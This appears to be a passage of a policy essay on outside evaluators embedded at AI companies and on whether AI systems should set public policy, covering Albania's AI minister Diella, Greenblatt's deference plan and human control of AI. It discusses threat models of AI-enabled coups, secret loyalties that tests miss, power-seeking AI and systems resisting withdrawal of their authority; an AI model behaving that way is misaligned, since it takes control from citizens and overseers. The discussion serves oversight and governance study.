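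Anthropic has given the most access so far. Six people from METR work in its offices with company equipment and have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require them to remove certain categories of information, and it decides what belongs in those categories. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

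This improves on the usual arrangement. For its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, had ten business days to run its own tests, and let Anthropic review and edit the summary. By November it was publicly disagreeing with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic redacted parts of the related assessment of its research, but METR was free to disclose that it had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the redactions.

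Anthropic compares the evaluators to examiners who work inside banks. But METR is there because Anthropic invited it, while US bank examiners work for government agencies with legal powers, and a bank can't turn them away.

### OpenAI's narrower terms

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. The programme OpenAI announced in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire gives them less. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, have six weeks to study OpenAI's alignment tests. They may not publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Transluce takes no payment for the work.

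Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms of the arrangement. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. That right is valuable because readers who know what is missing can give the conclusion less weight.

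Goodfire's role is closer to consulting, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. An evaluator that might sell itself to the company it examines has a conflict of interest that a ban on owning shares doesn't cover.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It has a fair point that these are pilots, but an auditor would expect to learn from employees'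 conversations about problems that nobody put in a formal document.

### Audits that companies can't refuse

All these arrangements depend on the companies' goodwill. Illinois will be the first US state to make audits compulsory. A law signed in July 2026 requires large developers of frontier models to have an independent audit every year from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). A developer that dislikes the findings will then be unable to end the audits. But if developers choose and pay the auditors, the auditors will have the same reason to be lenient as the pollution auditors in Gujarat. Public money could help. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

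A sealed AI auditor might ease the dispute over secrets. OpenAI won't show outsiders its Slack messages, but it might let a model search them for the answer to one agreed question, such as whether staff had raised a safety concern that the company's published assessment omits. If the answer were yes, human assessors could ask to see the messages. Choosing the model would be the hard part, because the strongest candidates come from OpenAI and from competitors who would gain if OpenAI failed the audit. An open model from a neutral developer would avoid that conflict of interest, but it would probably be less capable, and OpenAI could practise against its own copy before the audit began.

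## Should AI systems make public policy?

AI systems could carry out a good deal of public policy, but the case for letting them choose its goals is much weaker. A parliament might decide that every child should live within five kilometres of a school, and leave an AI system to find the sites, compare the builders' bids and pay the winner. Voters can check whether the schools exist and what they cost. If the system also chose to spend the money on schools instead of hospitals, voters could not check that choice in the same way, because they disagree about which matters more.

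In practice it's easy to cross from carrying out goals to choosing them without noticing. Take a government that scores bids for a new school on price and quality:

score = *w* × price score + (1 − *w*) × quality score

Suppose bids for a school contract are scored on price and quality, and the weight *w* is the share of the score that depends on price. The cheapest bid gets a price score of 100, and more expensive bids get proportionally less. Alder bids €10 million and earns 70 for quality. Birch bids €12 million, for a price score of 83, and earns 90 for quality. If price counts for 60%, Alder wins by 88 to 86. If it counts for 40%, Birch wins by 87 to 82. The right weight depends on how much the public wants to pay for a better school, which can't be determined from the bids. An AI system that calculates the scores is carrying out policy, but it would be making policy if it set *w*.

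### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as a minister. It had launched in January as a chatbot on the government's website, with Microsoft's help, according to the Associated Press's *Albania's prime minister appoints an AI-generated 'minister' to tackle corruption* (2025). Diella was to take over public procurement, the buying of goods and works with public money. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that Rama promised tenders would be "100% incorruptible".

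Albania had good reason to want this. It ranked 91st of 182 countries in Transparency International's 2025 corruption index, according to OSW, a Polish research institute. International IDEA's *Albania* (2025) records that in October 2025 prosecutors announced an indictment of the deputy prime minister for allegedly manipulating tenders for a €190 million tunnel project. Rama called her innocent but dismissed her after weeks of controversy.

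Diella has no legal powers. A presidential decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, and the official list of ministers did not include Diella. Opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to annul the provisions behind the appointment. They argued that the government had created a new ministerial structure without a constitutional basis, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026).

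The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) prints its announcement, which states that using AI cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers. The full reasons followed a month later. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the court describing Diella as a program without legal capacity that officials use to process data in tenders. The rules on who may be a minister therefore don't apply to it. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down.

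On paper, then, Diella has no authority to take back. But the ruling leaves a gap, because a program whose recommendations officials always followed could steer as many contracts as a human minister without facing the rules on eligibility and conflicts of interest that apply to ministers.

The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built and runs Diella. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reports that in December 2025 a court put senior AKSHI officials under restrictions that included house arrest. Human prosecutors brought this case, as well as the one against the deputy prime minister. They accuse AKSHI officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, and more than €40 million in assets is under seizure orders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). By August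 nobody had been indicted, and the contracts for Diella itself were not among the suspect tenders. In a *New York Times* story reposted by Alfapress, Dr. Hoxhaj, an academic, pointed out in the government's favour that it had not interfered with the investigation.

More than a year after its appointment, Diella has hardly begun work on tenders. In a speech published in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said the government was ready to start building a new procurement system. Diella would collect bidders' paperwork from more than 40 public registers and oversee the technical specifications, price ceilings and evaluation of bids. The economy minister aims to bring AI into procurement by autumn 2027, according to the agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*. The government now says humans will still make the decisions, so Diella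 would only advise.

Even as advice, this goes beyond carrying out goals. Whoever writes the specification for a school influences what kind of school it will be, and a corrupt official can write one that only a friend's company can meet. A system that then scored the bids without error or bias would still pick that company. Rama's own figures suggest that ordinary reform can achieve a lot. Contracts negotiated without open competition fell from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% last year, before work on the new system had started.

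### The case for handing over more

The argument from corruption is strongest where people have lost control of their government, since they may not feel they are giving up much self-government. If bribes add 20% to the cost of €1 billion of roads, an AI system that wasted 5% through honest mistakes would still save the public €150 million. However, the officials who would install the system and write its instructions are the ones the public distrusts, so an honest system would be hardest to get in the countries that would gain most from it.

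Some problems also move too fast for ministers to handle as they happen. Andy Burnham, the UK prime minister, told a parliamentary committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). A cabinet can't meet while an attack is spreading through hospital computers, but it can decide beforehand which services to protect first and what the defending system may shut down. Speed is therefore a good reason to let AI carry out decisions, but a weaker reason to let it set priorities.

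Competition may push governments toward deference more than either argument does. If one country's AI system approves a safe factory in a week and its neighbour's officials take two years, investors will have a reason to build in the first country. Armies and AI companies face the same pressure. This makes deference more likely but not necessarily wise, since every country might prefer that all of them kept people in charge. A treaty could help if each country could check which decisions the others had handed over to AI.

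### Greenblatt's plan for deference

In a February 2026 essay for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt expects competitive pressure to make it steadily less feasible to avoid deferring to AI as systems improve, and he asks how people could defer more safely. He is writing about decisions on managing AI itself, such as when to build a more capable system, but governments would otherwise make many of these decisions.

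Greenblatt describes a range from no trust in AI to full deference, with partial deference in between. With partial deference, people trust AI on some tasks and still do or check others. For example, they might rely on AI for research but still make the strategic choices themselves until a later system could be trusted with those too. With full deference, people trust AI with everything and would be in trouble if it turned out to be seeking power for itself.

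Greenblatt wants AI systems to be wise as well as honest, which for him includes reasoning well where feedback is poor or absent. Policymaking requires both, because an honest adviser can still recommend a disastrous treaty whose harm may not appear for fifteen years. He suggests the judgement of top human experts as a reasonable target. He admits that those experts disagree strongly, but thinks evidence could resolve many of their disagreements. Evidence could plausibly settle whether a safety method works, but it won't settle how much risk people should accept for faster medical progress.

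The first system wouldn't have to be perfect. Greenblatt hopes for a "Basin of Good Deference", in which a system is good enough to make its successors more aligned, wiser and more competent than itself. A toy calculation shows how much the outcome could depend on the first system. Suppose a system with *f* serious faults builds a successor with *f*²/100, because a system with fewer faults is better at finding them. A first system with 80 faults then leads to successors with 64, 41 and 17, while one with 120 leads to 144, 207 and 430. Nobody knows whether real systems behave like this or where the threshold would lie. Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but says it is unclear how it works and how hard it is to reach.

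Greenblatt tentatively estimates that, after a good start, AI systems would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks, even with only a small lead over rivals, perhaps a month. But if the chance of a good start were 50%, and a bad start always led to failure, the overall chance of success would be about 45%. Rushing makes a good start less likely. Greenblatt warns that deferring in a hurry poses huge risks and that buying time would be far better. If no more time is available, though, he thinks a hurried handover to systems only just capable enough is probably the best option.

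He also wants to leave long-run choices of value to people, including how Earth should be governed, so even this plan for nearly complete deference doesn't let AI systems choose final goals. Some group of humans, or an institution that humans ultimately run, would still be able to correct the systems. But short-run decisions can remove long-run options. If a system wins a race by putting one government permanently ahead of all the others, it has already done much to decide how Earth will be governed.

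### Whoever controls the system

An AI system that makes policy has an operator, and its authority may pass to whoever can change its instructions. If officials were bound to follow Diella's recommendations, a person who could secretly edit the weight the system gives to price when it scores bids would control every close tender in Albania. Without such a system, that person might have to bribe a hundred officials to get the same control, which would be expensive, and any one of them might talk.

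Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar extend this worry to whole governments in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed help from others, who can refuse. This mattered in South Korea in December 2024, when the president declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Legislators got inside and voted the decree down within three hours, and the Constitutional Court later partly credited soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly. AI systems that replaced those soldiers and police might follow the same orders promptly.

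Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways AI could enable a coup. Leaders could openly deploy systems loyal to themselves, someone could build in a secret loyalty that tests fail to find, or a few people could keep the most capable systems for their own use. The paper proposes rules against AI help with coups, audits for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the most capable systems. A well-designed system could also refuse an illegal order more reliably than a frightened conscript. But parliament and the courts would need to know that it would refuse, and current tests are weakest at ruling out behaviour that a system or its maker conceals.

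### States that no longer need their people

People could also lose power without a coup. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that states serve their citizens partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and staff government offices. As AI takes over these roles, governments have less reason to respond to citizens. Elections might continue, but strikes, resignations and tax revolts would lose their force. Changes in the economy, culture and the state could also reinforce one another. For example, companies that no longer depend on workers could use their wealth to influence the law.

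Oil states offer a partial test of whether democracy survives when a government depends less on its people, because oil money reduces the need to tax them. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that oil wealth was associated with less democratic government. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed countries over long periods and found no such effect in general. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one afterwards, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when the state depends less on taxes. But an oil state still needs soldiers, teachers and clerks, and a highly automated state might not.

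### Keeping AI out of the vote

In *Can LLMs Advance Democratic Values?* (2024), Seth Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali argue that language models should stay well clear of formal democratic decisions. They reject the idea of improving democracy by having AI summarise what millions of people want or predict how each of them would vote on every bill. Taking part in those decisions has value apart from the results, so even a perfect prediction of someone's vote would not be that person's vote. And where people disagree deeply and have unequal power, the losers need a procedure they can see is fair. Anyone can understand a count of ballots and ask for a recount, whereas a model's summary of public opinion involves thousands of small judgements about what to leave out.

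This is a strong objection to replacing votes with predictions. It is weaker against using models to sort replies to a public consultation, because officials already summarise those replies and may leave things out too. A second model and a published sample of the original replies would give the public a reasonable way to check the sorting. Lazar and Manuali themselves see good uses for language models in the informal public sphere, where people look for information, argue and hold leaders to account.

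John Stuart Mill had a further objection to government by a superior mind. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he argued that people ruled by a good despot who managed everything well would become passive, since they'd have no reason to inform themselves about matters they couldn't affect. There is some modern evidence that taking part in government makes people more active citizens. John Gastil and colleagues, in *The Jury and Democracy* (2010), found that Americans who had seldom voted became somewhat more likely to vote after deliberating on a criminal jury. But most citizens never sit on a jury or a council. For them, self-government consists mainly of voting, arguing and occasionally fighting a local plan, all of which could continue if AI only carried out policy.

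### Burnham's call for lasting human control

On 30 November 2026 Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out his four proposed guardrails: people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers must be open about risks and incidents, independent experts must be able to check them, and AI must serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Britain will seek agreement on a "Manchester Compact" when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

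Burnham was responding mainly to AI that builds better AI. The UK's AI Security Institute had written to him that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them, though it said it was highly uncertain. His first guardrail still conflicts with full deference, since people who have fully deferred can't count on being able to step in. It's compatible with partial deference, and with an AI system that runs procurement under a minister who can switch it off.

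The principle that humans should control AI doesn't specify which humans. A dictator with a perfectly obedient AI police force would satisfy it. Burnham said that elected governments should shape AI's future, which rules out the dictator, but an elected leader with the same police force might never face another fair election. Formal control can also give humans little real power, as when a minister has the right to switch off an AI system but no other way to pay pensions.

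### Could people take the authority back after twenty years?

Raz's theory makes authority conditional on how well it serves people, and Estlund's objection makes it depend on more than knowledge, so on either view people may one day have good reason to withdraw it. Whether they could depends on what they had kept:

| What people need | After AI has carried out goals for twenty years | After AI has also chosen the goals for twenty years |
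|---|---|---|
| A legal right to end the arrangement | Probably intact, if parliament still makes the law | Doubtful, since the system or its operator could have changed the law |
| Evidence that something is wrong | Available, if outsiders can see the records | Weak, because the system also decides what counts as success |
| People who can do the work | Mostly gone, unless some have kept practising | Gone from parliament as well as from the offices |
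| Control of the computers, data and money | Depends on the contract with the operator | Probably with the operator or the system |
| The ability to agree on a replacement | Kept alive by ordinary politics | Possibly lost through disuse |

Britain's trade policy is a rough precedent for handing policy to AI and later taking it back. From 1973 European institutions negotiated Britain's trade agreements, and when voters chose in 2016 to leave the European Union, the government had very few experienced trade negotiators. It set up a new ministry and recruited its chief negotiating adviser from New Zealand's trade service. So a country can take back a power it hasn't used for more than forty years. But Britain had kept governing itself in most other areas, and it could hire from countries that still negotiated for themselves, which it couldn't have done if every country had left trade to AI.

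If a procurement ministry with 1,000 officials, spread evenly between the ages of 25 and 65, stopped hiring when an AI system took over, only 500 would remain after twenty years. All would be over 45, and none would have awarded a contract since the handover. If the ministry had instead kept 100 officials in practice by giving them a tenth of the tenders, and each experienced official could train one newcomer a year, the number of experienced officials would double annually and pass 1,000 in the fourth year. With only ten officials, rebuilding the staff would take seven years. Keeping a tenth of the work in human hands would mean giving something up every year, but it would let people withdraw the system's authority within about one parliamentary term.

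A hundred people can't preserve a society's ability to choose its goals democratically, because that ability depends on millions of people with different views being in the habit of arguing and then accepting the result. If an AI system set taxes for twenty years, no voter under about 38 would ever have voted on them. People could learn again, as they have in many former dictatorships, but they would have to do it while the system or its operator still controlled the budget and perhaps resisted the change.

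Competition could make withdrawal harder still. Suppose people had kept the skills and legal rights they needed, but slower human decisions would cut national income by a fifth. Voters might keep a system they no longer trusted because they couldn't afford to lose it.

### Captured human governments

Defenders of AI government can fairly reply that human rulers are hard to remove too. The Assad family ruled Syria for more than fifty years. In Albania, a February 2026 proposal would have prevented the suspension of ministers under criminal investigation, according to Transparency International EU. When rulers control the courts and count the votes, the people have already lost most of what they would need to remove them. An AI system with no family to enrich and no fear of prison might give up power more readily, if its makers had succeeded in making it correctable.

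The reply shows that irrevocable power is not unique to AI, and it weakens the case for refusing any AI role under a captured government, but it gives much less support to letting AI choose the goals of policy. Human rulers grow old, quarrel over the succession and depend on people who may desert them, as Assad's soldiers did in 2024. AI could free a ruler from that dependence, and an AI system need not age. A captured government is also the most likely to install a system that serves its own interests. Its people might gain from an AI that publishes every contract, because they could use the information against their rulers, but they would gain nothing from an AI policymaker that those rulers controlled.

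A law can make it easier to withdraw an AI system's authority by giving that authority an expiry date. In Britain, the armed forces' system of command and discipline lapses unless Parliament passes a new act at least every five years. An AI procurement system could work under the same rule, so that it would end unless a majority voted to keep it. But Parliament will renew the system every time if no officials are left who can award a contract.
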